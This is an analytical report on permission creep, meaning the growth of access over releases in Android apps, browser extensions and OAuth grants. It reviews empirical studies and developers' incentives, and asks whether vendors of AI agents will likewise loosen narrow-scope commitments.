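# Why narrowly scoped software accumulates permissions, and what this implies for AI agents

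## What permission creep is, and the inference from apps to AI agents

Permission creep is net growth in a program's access over successive releases. For example, a phone app might have access to two kinds of data when it is installed and seven after three years of updates. Researchers have measured the pattern mainly in Android apps, but it may also matter for AI agents, products in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, websites or connected accounts. Some vendors sell agents with a narrow scope, such as an assistant that can read a calendar but not change it. If ordinary software that starts narrow tends to end up broad, the limits on these agents may loosen too. How well the comparison holds depends on what kinds of access grew in the older software, why they grew and who could have stopped it.

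### How a program gets access

Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) explained in *Android Permissions Demystified* that an Android app can open only its own files by default. For anything else it needs a permission, which is a grant, enforced by the platform, that lets a program use a resource such as a camera, a contact list or a website's contents. Before smartphones existed, Saltzer and Schroeder defined a permission in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* as a particular form of allowed access, so permission to read a file is separate from permission to write to it.

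On Android, Google's operating system for phones, developers list an app's permissions in a file called the manifest, which ships with the app. Android grants low-risk permissions, such as changing the wallpaper, at installation without asking. It labels permissions that guard personal data or sensitive device functions "dangerous", and these require the user's agreement. Up to version 5.1, users had to accept the whole list to install an app. *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* (Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2020) reports that an update adding a dangerous permission would not start until the user approved it. Since version 6, released in October 2015, apps have had to ask for dangerous permissions while running. Users can withdraw a grant at any time, according to the Android Open Source Project, which documents the system for device makers.

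Android also sorts dangerous permissions into groups to limit the number of dialogs, according to Google's *Permissions on Android*. Reading contacts and changing contacts belong to the same group, so the user answers one question for both. The guide warns developers that any library (ready-made code from another author) they include brings its own permission requirements.

A browser extension, a small program that adds features to a browser, has a manifest too. In Chrome, the manifest lists permissions for browser functions, such as storing data, separately from host permissions, which let the extension read or change pages on named websites or on all websites. The sample manifest in Google's developer documentation requests three browser functions and one website at installation. It lists all other websites as optional, so the extension can access them only if the user agrees at run time.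 The activeTab permission gives an extension access to a single tab until the user closes the tab or moves to another page, according to *Extension Permissions*, a technical document for Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome.

OAuth is a standard that lets one online service use part of a person's account at another. Before it existed, people gave the outside service their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the drawbacks. The outside service had to store the password, it could reach far more than it needed, and the owner could shut it out only by changing the password, which also shut out every other service that used it. In Hardt's example of how OAuth works, a printing service needs a customer's photos. The customer signs in at a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. The server then issues the printing service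 a token, a string of characters that represents specific rights for a set period.

An OAuth scope is a named part of the account that a token can cover. The printing service requests the scopes it wants, and the server may grant fewer. When the token expires, the service can renew it with the same scopes or fewer, but it needs a new authorization to get more. Google may ask users of Apps Script, its tool for automating documents and mail, to consent again when an updated script needs additional scopes (Google, 2025). This new request is called re-consent.

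OAuth requests can also be too broad from the start. Denniss (2019), in *OAuth 2.0 Incremental Authorization*, warned that asking upfront for every scope a service might ever need leads to excessive grants, and proposed asking for each scope when it is needed. Google's *Requesting additional permissions* illustrates the method with a music app that asks for basic user information at sign-in, and for access to Google Drive only when the user first saves a playlist there.

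### The terms, in four releases of a flashlight app

A program's scope is everything it may read and do, as set by its permissions and the tasks its maker offers it for. This is broader than in OAuth, where a scope is one named part of the access to an account. Least privilege means that a program should hold only the access its task needs; *Curbing Android Permission Creep*, by Vidas, Christin and Cranor, cites Saltzer and Schroeder for this principle. A program is overprivileged when, at a given time, it holds permissions its functions do not need. Permission creep is growth in a program's access from one release to another, whether or not the program needs the added access. Function creep is the use of existing access for a purpose other than the one the user granted it for.

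Suppose a flashlight app runs on a platform that requires separate permissions for the flash, the camera image and location.

| Release | What changes | Permissions held | Permissions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The app turns the phone's light on and off | Flash | Flash |
| 2 | At users' request, the developer adds a magnifier and a light that comes on at dusk | Flash, camera, location | Flash, camera, location |
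| 3 | The developer removes the magnifier but leaves its permission in the manifest | Flash, camera, location | Flash, location |
| 4 | The app begins to send the user's location to an advertising company | Flash, camera, location | Flash, location |

Release 1 satisfies least privilege. Release 2 is permission creep because the app now holds three permissions instead of one, but it isn't overprivileged, since the magnifier needs the camera and the app needs its location to calculate when dusk falls. In release 3, the app becomes overprivileged without gaining anything. Release 4 is function creep. The permissions are unchanged, but the developer now earns money from the location that the user supplied so that the light would come on in the evening. Someone who compared only the permission lists would notice release 2, which users had asked for, but miss release 4.

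The literature does not always separate these terms. Vidas and colleagues (2011) used "permission creep" for what this report calls overprivilege, and their tool compares an app's manifest with its source code at a single point in time and flags surplus permissions. Taylor and Martinovic (2016), in *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store*, used the phrase for change across updates, which is the sense needed for a question about releases. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines function creep more broadly than the flashlight case suggests, as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. An essay from the AI Now Institute objects that such definitions treat function creep as an exception, when algorithmic systems normally develop by taking on new uses.

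"Need" is the hardest of these words to define. Vidas and colleagues discuss a battery monitor that requests the phone's location. If its code calls the location function, they count the permission as needed, even though few people would expect a battery monitor to use location data. Suppose the flashlight's developer had dropped the dusk feature in release 4 and kept the advertising. Vidas and colleagues' test would flag the leftover camera permission but pass the location permission, because the code would still call for location. Most people who downloaded a flashlight would say the location permission should fail.

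Felt and colleagues applied the same type of test with a program called Stowaway, which compared the permissions an app requested with those its code could use. About a third of 940 Android apps requested more than their code could use, and over half of those requested just one extra permission. Such a count leaves out permissions that the code uses for something the user never wanted, so it is likely to be lower than a count based on what the app is for.

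The permissions a program needs also depend on its platform. Vidas and colleagues mention an internet radio app that needs to contact only one address but has to request access to the whole network, because Android offered nothing narrower. Google, however, points out that an app can let its user take photos without declaring any permission, so a developer who requests camera access for that purpose may be doing it for convenience.

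### Cases that strain the definitions

Adding a camera permission for a magnifier that users requested still counts as permission creep, because the term describes growth and assigns no blame. Taylor and Martinovic, who use the term in their title, write that adding permissions "is not inherently bad". Some users may still object to a permission that others approve of. Rovio added a text-message permission to its game Angry Birds so that players could pay for items by SMS, and Vidas and colleagues report that users were outraged.

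Counting permissions becomes unreliable when the platform reorganizes them. Android 13 replaced a single permission for reading stored files with separate ones for images, video and audio (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026, *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*). An app that could already read all three kinds of file, and now lists three permissions instead of one, has gained no new access, so this is not permission creep. Similarly, a Chrome extension that can see the user's browsing history gains nothing by adding the permission for the most-visited sites, since the history already reveals them.

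Counting permissions can also lead to the opposite error, which is to miss growth in access. One host permission may cover a single website or the entire web, so an extension can replace a narrow permission with a broad one and gain far more access while the count stays the same. The definition requires access to grow, and the number of permissions is only a proxy for access, so a study that relies on counts has to deal with both errors.

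A change of owner illustrates the difference between permission creep and function creep. Akanji and colleagues imagine a two-factor login app that reads text messages to pick up one-time codes. If a buyer acquired the app and began mining those messages for advertising, this would be function creep alone, because the app would need no new permission. In their scenario, an update also adds permission to send messages, which a malicious buyer could use to run up charges on premium-rate numbers. This is permission creep as well, because the app can now do something it could not do before.

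The same scenario depends on Android's permission groups. Reading and sending messages belong to one group, and once the user approves one permission in a group, Android grants any others the app later requests from that group without asking. Calciati and colleagues showed this with BirthDayDroid, an open-source app that reads the contact list to remind people of birthdays. Posing as a malicious developer, they issued an update that also requested the list of accounts on the phone, such as Facebook and Twitter, and sent that list to their own server. Android granted the new permission automatically because it was in the contacts group. Akanji and colleagues repeated the test with their own apps on Android 16 and found that all nine groups they tried still work this way, with no dialog or notice.

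In these cases the apps' access grew, even though the user had approved the permission group from the beginning and was taken to have agreed to whatever was added. Before its update, BirthDayDroid did not declare the accounts permission and could not use it; afterwards it could. Permission creep therefore includes growth that nobody approved and growth that nobody saw, and whether users consented is a separate question.

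### The inference under examination

Vendors of AI agents sometimes state that a product will stay within a certain scope in future releases. Such a statement is a narrow-scope commitment. It differs from a launch limit, a restriction the vendor announces when it releases the product, which need not carry any promise about later versions. Neither is necessarily a binding limit, one that the vendor cannot lift alone, cheaply or unnoticed. The history of apps and other software suggests a prediction about narrow-scope commitments, and the reasoning has four premises:

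1. The access that programs hold normally grows over their releases.
2. The cause is an imbalance of costs and gains, in which adding access pays the developer better than removing it, and commercial pressure sustains that imbalance.
3. Vendors of AI agents face the same imbalance.
4. Nothing outside the vendor stops the growth.

Therefore vendors will tend to relax the narrow-scope commitments in their agent products.

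Whether access normally grows depends on what "normally" means. Taylor and Martinovic found that most updated apps changed no permissions, although additions were more common than removals among those that did. The claim is consistent with that finding if it describes the direction of change rather than what happens to every program. It would be in doubt if a broad sample of software, followed for several years, lost access about as often as it gained it. Google's *Permissions and User Data*, a guide for Android developers, offers evidence of this kind. It reports that many developers reduce their permissions after first publishing an app, and that requests for three popular permissions had declined. Both findings can be true because Google's trend covers three permissions, whereas Taylor and Martinovic counted every dangerous permission in apps that had received an update.

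Evidence that permissions grow for other reasons would weaken the claim that commercial pressure is the cause. Felt and colleagues concluded that Android developers were trying to follow least privilege and failing, in part because the documentation was thin. It stated the permission requirements of 78 functions, while their tests found requirements for 1,259. Such mistakes need no commercial motive. They fit the premise only if developers leave them in place because correcting them takes time and earns nothing. One way to test this is to see whether better documentation is enough to eliminate the surplus permissions. Equal growth in free software that nobody sells would also be evidence against commercial pressure as the cause.

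Google's guide cites an experiment in which people choosing between two apps with the same functions were on average three times as likely to install the one that asked for fewer permissions. If people show the same preference outside experiments, and when an app they already use is updated, developers may have more reason to avoid adding access than the premise supposes.

Whether agent vendors are in the same position as app developers depends on their customers and liabilities. An app may hold an unused camera permission for years without causing trouble, but an agent with an unneeded permission to send email could use it by mistake on any working day, and the vendor might have to answer for the result. The comparison would be weaker if there were evidence that customers turn down agents with wide access, that insurers or courts make such access expensive, or that agents do their jobs equally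 well with less of it. It would be stronger if there were evidence that each newly connected account makes an agent easier to sell.

The last premise is more useful if it means that outside restraint usually fails, since a single well-documented case would refute the claim that it never works. The relevant evidence is how often, and for how long, a platform, a regulator or a large customer has halted or reversed the growth in permissions. One candidate is Google Play's 2018 decision to restrict text-message and call-log permissions to apps that users had chosen as their default for those tasks. For agents, it is also unclear whether anyone stands between vendor and user as an app store does, since a vendor that also runs the platform would be enforcing the rules against itself.

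The premises are also about access, while the conclusion is about a commitment to scope, which includes the tasks a vendor offers its product for. A vendor could add several permissions and still keep its commitment, or break it without adding any. For example, an agent sold to sort email might start answering messages after an update if its account access already covered sending. Comparing lists of permissions would not reveal this change.

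## How permissions grew in mobile apps

Researchers who compared successive releases of Android apps between 2009 and 2016 found that developers added permissions more often than they removed them. The difference was large among popular apps in the early years. It was smaller across the whole store, and by 2016 removals outnumbered additions in some quarters. The evidence from later years is thinner, and some of it doesn't follow the same apps over time.

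### Additions and removals, 2009 to 2016

*Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,703 versions of 237 apps. The apps were drawn from the 50 most popular free apps in each category of Google's store, with older versions taken from online archives, and included only if at least one version was available from every year from 2009 to 2012. Developers added permissions 857 times and removed them 183 times, a net gain of about 2.8 permissions per app over three years or more. In about 16% of the apps, the permissions never changed.

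Android's own list of permissions grew from 103 to 165 in this period, but Wei and colleagues could attribute fewer than 3% of apps' permission additions and removals to changes in Android.

About two-thirds (66.11%) of the increases included at least one dangerous permission. That label was broader in 2012 than it is now and covered, for example, internet access, which Android now grants without asking. By today's definition, fewer of these increases would count as involving personal data.

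Wei and colleagues also ran Stowaway, the program that Felt and colleagues had built, on every version of the apps. They reported that 44.8% of the apps were overprivileged, but this figure doesn't measure growth because it includes the 25.2% that were overprivileged from beginning to end. The other 19.6% became overprivileged along the way, while 11.6% of the apps stopped being overprivileged, so the overall share rose by about eight percentage points.

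Preinstalled apps changed their permissions much less. Wei and colleagues extracted 346 of these apps from manufacturers' system software and found that 63% had never changed their permissions. The apps started with more access, because manufacturers can give their own apps permissions that outside developers cannot get. Two-thirds of the preinstalled apps were overprivileged.

The sample of 237 apps was small and included only successful products. Taylor and Martinovic covered the whole store, using seven snapshots taken between October 2014 and June 2016, but counted only dangerous permissions. About 86% of apps received no update in a given quarter. Among those that did, 78.9% kept the same number of permissions, 13.2% added at least one, and 7.9% removed at least one, so 1.7 apps gained permissions for every one that lost them.

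Wei and colleagues had recorded 4.7 additions for every removal, but they counted individual permissions of every kind, so comparing the two figures does not prove that growth slowed. Taylor and Martinovic's own data provide better evidence of a slowdown. In the quarter ending in September 2015, 16.2% of updated apps added permissions and 5.6% removed some. In the quarter ending in June 2016, 11.7% added permissions and 9.8% removed some.

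Taylor and Martinovic (2017), in *To Update or Not to Update*, added a snapshot from September 2016 and followed the 380,843 apps that were present throughout. Their percentages this time refer to all of these apps, including those without an update:

| Quarter ending | Apps that added permissions | Apps that removed permissions |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | 2.15% | 1.04% |
| September 2015 | 2.67% | 1.26% |
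| December 2015 | 1.86% | 1.45% |
| March 2016 | 1.34% | 1.51% |
| June 2016 | 2.03% | 1.47% |
| September 2016 | 1.15% | 1.77% |

In two of the last three quarters, more apps lost permissions than gained them. This seriously qualifies the premise that access normally grows, because the sample is broad and the reversal comes at the end of the series. But the reversal is short, and it began soon after Android 6 introduced run-time permission requests. Over the whole period, additions averaged 1.87% per quarter and removals 1.42%.

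### What a quarterly rate means for one app

These percentages are small because most apps aren't updated in a given quarter. If 14% of apps receive an update in a quarter and 13.2% of those add a permission, then about 1.8% of all apps (0.14 × 0.132) add a permission that quarter. Taylor and Martinovic estimated that, in a store of 1.9 million apps, this meant over 35,000 apps adding permissions every three months.

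For someone who keeps an app for years, the cumulative chance of a change matters more than the chance in any one quarter. Suppose an app is updated every quarter for two years, and each quarter brings a 13.2% chance of an added permission, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one addition in the eight quarters is then 1 − 0.868^8, or about 68%. The same calculation for removals, which have a 7.9% chance each quarter, gives 1 − 0.921^8, or about 48%. The app would therefore be likely to gain a permission within two years even if most of its updates changed no permissions.

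The 68% estimate is weak because it assumes that quarters are independent. Some developers keep adding features that need new data, while others only fix bugs. In the extreme case, the same 13.2% of apps would add permissions every quarter, and the share that had grown after two years would still be 13.2%. Lasting differences between apps therefore pull the true figure below 68%. However, an app that already has location, contacts and camera access has fewer permissions left to request, so later additions may come from apps that have not yet grown, which would push the figure up. Removals also depend on additions, since a developer can remove only permissions the app holds, and some removals correct a recent mistake.

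A sample that Taylor and Martinovic drew for another purpose allows a rough check of the 1.8% quarterly rate. Of its 20,000 apps, 905 (4.5%) had added a permission. If 1.8% of apps had added one each quarter, independently of earlier quarters, about 9% would have done so over five quarters. The share may be lower partly because the same apps added permissions repeatedly, and partly because some apps joined the store midway and had less time to add any.

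Few apps are updated every quarter, which is the rate the 68% estimate assumes. Taylor and Martinovic found four or more updates in two years for 45% of the most popular apps, but for only 5% of apps chosen at random. Their snapshots could miss updates that came close together, so the real shares were probably higher, but the estimate still applies only to the minority of apps that are updated often.

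That minority includes many of the apps that people use. In samples from the 2016 study, 18% of apps with more than a million downloads had added a permission, compared with just under 5% of the rest. The popular group had only 202 apps, but the difference was statistically significant. More frequent updates may explain part of the gap. Free apps were also more likely to add permissions than paid ones (4.8% compared with 2.1%), and Taylor and Martinovic suspected that advertising libraries were the reason.

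### How much access the apps gained

On average, apps gained permissions slowly. Taylor and Martinovic found that the mean number of dangerous permissions in apps with over a million downloads rose from 5.1 to 5.5 in 20 months. At that pace, a popular app would take about four years to gain one. The mean rose from 2.44 to 2.54 for apps with between a thousand and a million downloads, and from 3.47 to 3.50 for those with fewer. Their 2017 paper has lower averages for popular apps, rising from 3.40 to 3.58 in two years, and at that rate gaining one permission would take about eleven years. Both papers show an increase, but its speed is uncertain.

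These averages include apps that nobody was updating, and they don't show how much some apps changed. In the 2016 data, about 60% of the roughly 86,000 recorded increases were of a single permission, but in 262 cases an app added ten or more dangerous permissions between two snapshots. An app could therefore go from two permissions to seven in three years, but that would be far from typical.

The totals are also a poor measure of severity. The permissions that developers added most often in 2015 and 2016 were for changing the calendar, getting the phone's approximate location, reading and writing shared storage, and listing the user's accounts. A count gives each of these the same weight as access to the microphone. In the older sample, the five most common additions included permission to make the phone vibrate and to check whether it had a network connection. An app could gain both without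 getting access to any personal information about its user.

Some growth was also temporary. Taylor and Martinovic found about 17,000 cases in which a permission was absent in one snapshot, present in a later one and then absent again. Nearly half involved permission to change the calendar, and they traced these cases mainly to tools that generate apps automatically. They thought the pattern suggested that developers were confused, partly because 81% of the apps had fewer than 50,000 downloads. It also occurred in apps from large companies, such as Avast's security app, which briefly requested approximate location.

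The same paper's figures imply that developers added at least 144,000 permissions. If both tallies cover the same apps, these reversals had cancelled about 12% of the additions by the end of the study. The true proportion would be higher, because quarterly snapshots miss brief changes and some developers will have removed permissions after June 2016. In the apps that Wei and colleagues followed, when a permission changed, the developer added it and kept it in 90% of cases.

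Popular apps could also drop permissions in larger numbers. Facebook's app acquired many dangerous permissions early on, later dropped many of them, and then began adding them again more slowly.

### Permissions that arrive before the code that uses them

Store snapshots show when an app requests a permission, but not when it starts using it. *How do Apps Evolve in Their Permission Requests?* (Calciati and Gorla, 2017) examined both in over 14,000 releases of 227 Android apps. The apps tended to request more permissions as they developed, and many of the new permissions initially had no matching code. Calciati and Gorla noted that an app may drop a permission without losing functionality. They also cautioned that incomplete information can bias the popular tools for detecting overprivilege. This caution applies to the 44.8% figure that Wei and colleagues obtained with Stowaway.

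Later writers have greatly overstated the size of this study. *Who's Watching You Zoom?* (2025) reports that it covered 14,000 apps, 49% of which increased their requests. The study's abstract refers to 14,000 releases, and *Runtime Permission Issues in Android Apps* (2021) also gives 14,000 releases, of 227 apps. The error may have come from a 2018 paper that Calciati and Gorla wrote with others, which describes their earlier work as a study of over 14,000 applications. The 49% figure is not in the abstract and remains unconfirmed. If it is correct, it refers to about 111 apps, not nearly 7,000.

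*What did Really Change with the new Release of the App?* (Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2018) examined 14,880 releases of 235 apps, each with at least 50 releases, published between August 2008 and January 2017. The researchers identified new calls to Android functions that require a permission Android classes as "dangerous", and checked whether the app had first requested that permission in the same release or an earlier one. In 1,047 cases, the app first requested the permission in the same release as the new call. In 9,360 cases, about nine times as many, it had already requested the permission in an earlier release.

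Some of those permissions had presumably been unused until then, but the ratio does not show how many. An app might use location for a map and two years later add a weather forecast that also needs location. The forecast's code would count among the 9,360, even though the app had been using the permission all along. Whether the permission had been unused or not, the user would see no new permission listed when the new use began.

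Calciati and colleagues also found that apps usually had a permission before they gained a way to send the sensitive data it covered off the phone. Of the 202 new routes they identified from a protected source, such as the phone's location, to the internet, only 30 came with a newly requested permission, while 170 relied on one from an earlier release. In about a sixth of the cases the app's layout had not changed either, so a user would have had little reason to notice. Counts of permissions therefore understate the growth in what apps did with personal data.

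Release histories may also understate the growth in access itself. Calciati and colleagues (2020) report that before Android 6, most developers habitually requested extra permissions in their first releases. A developer who did so would not need to ask again when a later feature required one of them. Because release histories begin with the first release, they show such an app's permissions as stable even if its use of the phone expanded for years.

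### Apps that drop out of the record

Every study that follows apps over time has to leave out those that disappear. Wei and colleagues collected versions of 1,420 apps but kept only those with a version from each year, which excluded five out of six. Taylor and Martinovic calculated their averages from apps present in every snapshot. By June 2016, their database held 728,445 apps that were no longer in the store and about two million that still were.

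If developers who expand their apps are also the ones who stay in business, the surviving apps overstate how much software in general grows. They would understate it if apps that asked for too many permissions were more likely to leave the store, because users avoided them or Google removed them. The studies don't show which effect is larger. For products that their makers continue to develop, however, the surviving apps are the better comparison, since abandoned apps can't gain permissions even if their developers would have added them.

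### The record after 2016

Taylor and Martinovic's series ends in September 2016, and no later study in this group repeats their count of permissions added and removed across the store. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Evolving Permission Usage in Android Apps* (2025) covers 5,028 apps from Google's store from 2019 to 2023. It uses different apps for each year (778 for 2019 and 1,154 for 2023, for example), so it can show a change in the mix of apps but not whether any particular app gained access.

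In that study, some permissions became more common and others less. Among apps that no antivirus program had flagged and in which the researchers found at least one permission, the share with precise location rose from 90% to 97%, while the share with permission to write to shared storage fell from 76% to 47%. The camera appeared in 51% of the apps in 2019 and 49% in 2022. Its count for 2023 is zero, but the table lists only ten permissions for each year, so the camera had almost certainly fallen out of the top ten.

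Even these figures are a doubtful record of what apps requested. The researchers searched the apps' decompiled code for permission names instead of reading the manifests, and a library's code may mention a permission that the app never declares. This search method could explain why nearly every app seems to involve precise location, when Taylor and Martinovic found it on the permission lists of only 25% of apps in 2016. It could also explain an apparent fall in internet access from 76% of apps to 58%, which is hard to believe for phone apps in 2023.

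Two other studies follow the same apps into recent years, but they look at only one type of growth, in which an app adds permissions within a permission group and Android grants them without asking. Calciati and colleagues (2020) analyzed about 2.9 million app releases that came out after Android 6 launched. About 17% of the apps from ApkPure, an independent app store, made at least one such addition, as did 7% of those from AndroZoo, a research archive. The study had about 17 releases per app from ApkPure and only four from AndroZoo, so it had more chances to observe growth in the ApkPure apps.

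Many of these additions gave the apps no new access. In the AndroZoo data, 39,737 apps requested permission to read shared storage when they could already write to it, and Android already lets apps that can write to shared storage read it. The 7% appears to include these apps, and the 17% appears to include 1,322 similar ones. If these apps gained nothing else, leaving them out would reduce the 7% to about 2% and the 17% to about 6%. The remaining additions were more substantial, such as the 148 ApkPure apps that went from approximate to precise location. Across both collections, the researchers confirmed that apps had working code for at least 56% of the permissions they acquired in this way.

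Akanji and colleagues extended the comparison to 19.3 million app files from 5.97 million apps, dated 2013 to 2025. They compared each release with the one before it and flagged any new permission from a group the earlier release already used. Their rule, as they describe it, would also count the redundant storage permissions. It leaves out removals and requests for a new group, such as a flashlight app's first request for the microphone. Even with data up to 2025, the comparison therefore can't show whether apps in general still gain more permissions than they lose.

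## Why a release adds more permissions than it removes

With each release, a developer can add or remove permissions. A new permission may put off some users, but it usually comes with something the developer wants, such as a feature or data that advertisers will pay for. Removing an old permission takes work, may break the app and brings little benefit, because few users notice. If this account is right, permissions accumulate even when every decision is reasonable and nobody plans to collect more data.

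### Two tests at each release

A developer adds a permission when

F + D > L

F is the expected gain from the feature that needs the permission, D is the expected gain from the data the permission gives access to, and L is the value of the users who leave or never install the app because of the request. F or D may be zero.

A developer removes a permission that the app has stopped using when

B > W + R + O

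B is the benefit of removing the permission, such as new users who prefer a shorter permission list. W is the engineering work, R is the expected loss from breaking something, and O is the value of keeping the permission for later use. If the permission still earns money, the lost income also counts against removal.

The loss at the prompt also affects the second test, because a developer who gives up a permission and later wants it back may have to ask users again and lose some of them. O is therefore roughly the chance of wanting the permission back, multiplied by L. A prompt that drives many people away discourages developers both from adding a permission and from giving up one that users have already accepted.

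Suppose a recipe app has 100,000 users, each worth $1 to its developer over the rest of the app's life. One release adds location access so that the app can show offers from nearby supermarkets. Two years later the supermarkets end the deal, the developer deletes the feature, and nothing in the app uses location any more.

| Decision | Gains | Costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add location | $3,000 from the feature; $2,000 from better-paid advertising | $2,000, because 2% of users leave at the prompt | $3,000 ahead, so the developer adds it |
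| Remove location two years later | $300 from new users who prefer a shorter list | $400 for the work; $200 for a 2% risk of a $10,000 fault; $500 for a 25% chance of repeating the $2,000 loss at a prompt | $800 behind, so the developer keeps it |

Removal becomes less attractive as the app ages. The app has fewer new users left to win, so the $300 benefit shrinks, while the work and the risk still cost $600. Even a developer who was certain never to need location again would leave the permission in place. Removal would be worthwhile only if something changed these figures, such as a store threatening to delist the app or a tool that could find and delete unused permissions safely.

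Few developers would calculate like this, and fewer still could estimate O. The tests are useful because researchers can look for evidence on each term separately. They also allow for exceptions. Some updates remove permissions, so B must sometimes be large enough.

### Features that users and clients ask for

Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid interviewed 19 app developers and surveyed 309 smartphone users in the United Kingdom for *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023). All the developers named features and requirements as the main reason for adding permissions. One had added location access because a client needed to track parcels. Likewise, 79.6% of the users said they granted permissions to get an app's functions and features.

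Interviews are weaker evidence about motives than about working habits, because developers may be more willing to talk about features than about selling data. The researchers recruited 14 of the 19 developers through freelancing websites, and a freelancer may not know why a client wants a particular permission.

Demand for features explains why developers add permissions, but not why they keep them after removing the features that used them. It also doesn't explain why many apps request a permission before any of their code uses it, unless the developers are planning ahead.

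Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who studied the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, also linked software growth to features in the laws of software evolution he formulated from the 1970s onward. According to one law, a program in everyday use must keep gaining functions to keep its users satisfied. According to another, a program becomes more complex as it changes unless its developers work to prevent this.

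Lehman's laws generalize from measurements of large systems, but those measurements concern functions and code rather than permissions. A recipe app could gain a timer, a unit converter and a shopping list without any new access to personal data. The law about complexity is more relevant to the second test. Developers find it harder to confirm that nothing depends on an old permission when the code is tangled, which raises both W and R.

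The programmer Jamie Zawinski made the other claim, partly as a joke: "Every program attempts to expand until it can read mail." *Zawinski's Law*, an entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, explains his belief that all truly useful programs come under pressure to become platforms for other work. This is an experienced observer's description, unsupported by measurements.

Zawinski added that programs that cannot expand are replaced by programs that can. This mechanism differs from the two tests because it works through users' choices between products. If people abandoned narrow apps for broad ones, the typical app could end up with more access without any existing app gaining any. Researchers could test this by checking whether apps with few permissions disappear sooner than broader apps of the same kind.

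### The commercial value of data

In Taylor and Martinovic's sample, free apps added permissions about twice as often as paid ones. This would make sense if free apps earn their money from users' data, but free and paid apps differ in many other ways.

Kummer and Schulte (2018), in *When Private Information Settles the Bill*, had a better way to separate data from features. They collected prices, permissions and measures of demand for about 300,000 apps in Google's store in 2012, and collected more data in 2014. They classed 25 permissions as sensitive because these gave access to a user's identity, location, profile or communications. Free apps had an average of 1.19 sensitive permissions, and paid apps had 0.52.

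They then looked for apps that developers offered in both free and paid versions. After reading the descriptions, they kept 354 pairs with no apparent difference in functions. Some of the free versions requested more sensitive permissions than the paid versions, while the reverse was rare. Because the paid version worked without the extra permissions, the app's functions cannot explain them. The most likely explanation is advertising or some other income from data.

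The same study provides rough figures for the first test. Among apps with similar prices and functions, demand was about 6% lower for those that requested a sensitive permission. Based on how demand responded to price, Kummer and Schulte calculated that users treated such a request like a price increase of 2 to 3 euro cents. Developers seemed to value the access at 24 to 30 cents, judging by the sales income they gave up for it. If these figures are even roughly right, adding a sensitive permission usually benefits the developer.

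Both estimates are uncertain. The 2 to 3 cents is a lower bound because good apps tend to have both more permissions and more users, which hides some of the loss. Among the paired apps, a version with sensitive permissions was about 15 percentage points more likely to be the free one, and multiplying that by an average price of 2 euros gives the 30 cents. Across all apps the difference was 3.3 points, which gives only about 7 cents. Developers may also benefit from free apps in ways unrelated to data, such as gaining a large audience. At 7 cents, the gap between developers and users remains but is much smaller.

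A comparison of Google's and Apple's app stores supports the claim that an app loses some users by requesting permissions. In 2012 Google's store showed people an app's permissions before they installed it, and Apple's did not. Among 192 apps available in both stores, those with sensitive permissions ranked about 13 places lower in Google's store, relative to their position in Apple's. The result was only weakly significant, and most of the apps sampled were successful.

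Other evidence suggests that income from user data explains only some of the permissions apps hold. *The Price is (Not) Right* (Han, Reyes and colleagues, 2020) compared 5,877 free Android apps with their paid versions. Where the free version had at least one dangerous permission, 74% of the paid versions had all the same dangerous permissions. If developers had requested those permissions only to make money from free users, more of the paid versions should have dropped them.

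Developers may have kept the permissions because the functions needed them, because they collected data from paying customers too, or because they built both versions from the same code and saw no reason to spend time on the permission list. Han and colleagues ran the apps and recorded what each one sent over the network. Among paid versions whose free versions transmitted personal information, 52% transmitted none of the same kinds. Developers thus appear to have stopped collecting data more readily than they gave up permissions, as we would expect from the second test. The comparison is loose because some of the information was device identifiers that an app can read without a dangerous permission.

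Taylor and Martinovic also found that, across the store, paid apps accounted for 126 of the 365 cases in which an app gained nine or more dangerous permissions between two snapshots, though they made up about a tenth of the random sample. Income from data does not readily explain this. The numbers are small, so a few developers with many similar apps could have produced the result.

Most of this evidence compares different apps at one time, but the claim is about changes between releases. Fewer than one in a thousand of the apps that Kummer and Schulte followed changed both its business model and its number of sensitive permissions over five months, so they could conclude little about individual apps that made such changes. *Delaying Informed Consent* (2019) found that when Android introduced run-time permission requests, developers whose apps requested more than their functions required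 put off the change. This suggests that those developers valued the access.

### Code from other companies

A developer may also add a permission because a library needs it. In interviews by Tahaei and colleagues, libraries were the second main reason for adding permissions, after features. One developer learned that a library had added permissions to the app only when Google's store issued a warning about them. The library still worked after the developer removed those permissions.

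Advertising libraries are the best-documented case. They download and display ads, and the developer gets a share of the income. In *Longitudinal Analysis of Android Ad Library Permissions*, Book, Pridgen and Wallach (2013) found 68 such libraries, counting a few related services, in 114,000 popular free apps from Google's store. They had no archive of old library versions, but many apps still contained them, so they dated each version by the earliest app that included it. For AdMob, Google's own advertising library, these dates were on average 18 days before the official release, which was close enough to show a trend over several years.

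The researchers then searched each version for calls to Android functions that require a permission. The average library could use 3.3 permissions, and one called MobClix could use 15. Over about two and a half years, the share of libraries able to use a given permission rose for nearly every permission. It rose most for the permission to check the network connection, which helps a library load advertisements, and the permission to access an identifier for the phone. Book and colleagues concluded that most of the growth served to extract more data about users, not to make the libraries work better. A small but growing number of libraries could read contacts, account names or browser bookmarks.

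Location was the exception, as Google removed the location code from AdMob and many other libraries dropped theirs. Book and colleagues suggested that advertisers could get a good enough location from the phone's internet address, that location was worth less than companies had expected, or that privacy concerns had led developers to prefer libraries without it. The first two explanations would reduce D and the third would increase L, so any of them fits the first test. The decline shows that access can shrink even in an industry that depends on data.

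The study measured what the libraries were able to do, not what apps requested. A library runs with the permissions of the app that contains it, and it can check which ones the app has and use them. If a new version of a library started to read contacts in an app that already had access to them, this would be function creep with no permission added. The growth in the libraries' abilities therefore does not measure how many permissions they caused apps to add. Taylor and Martinovic could not separate the permissions added for libraries from those added for the app itself either, because the store lists one set of permissions for both.

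When a release includes a library, its permissions also depend on decisions by both the library's maker and the app's developer. The maker gains data from every app that includes the library, while each developer loses any users who object. A developer who wants the advertising income may accept the whole library without considering each permission. Tahaei and colleagues recommend that makers divide libraries into smaller parts, so that developers can include only the functions and permissions they want.

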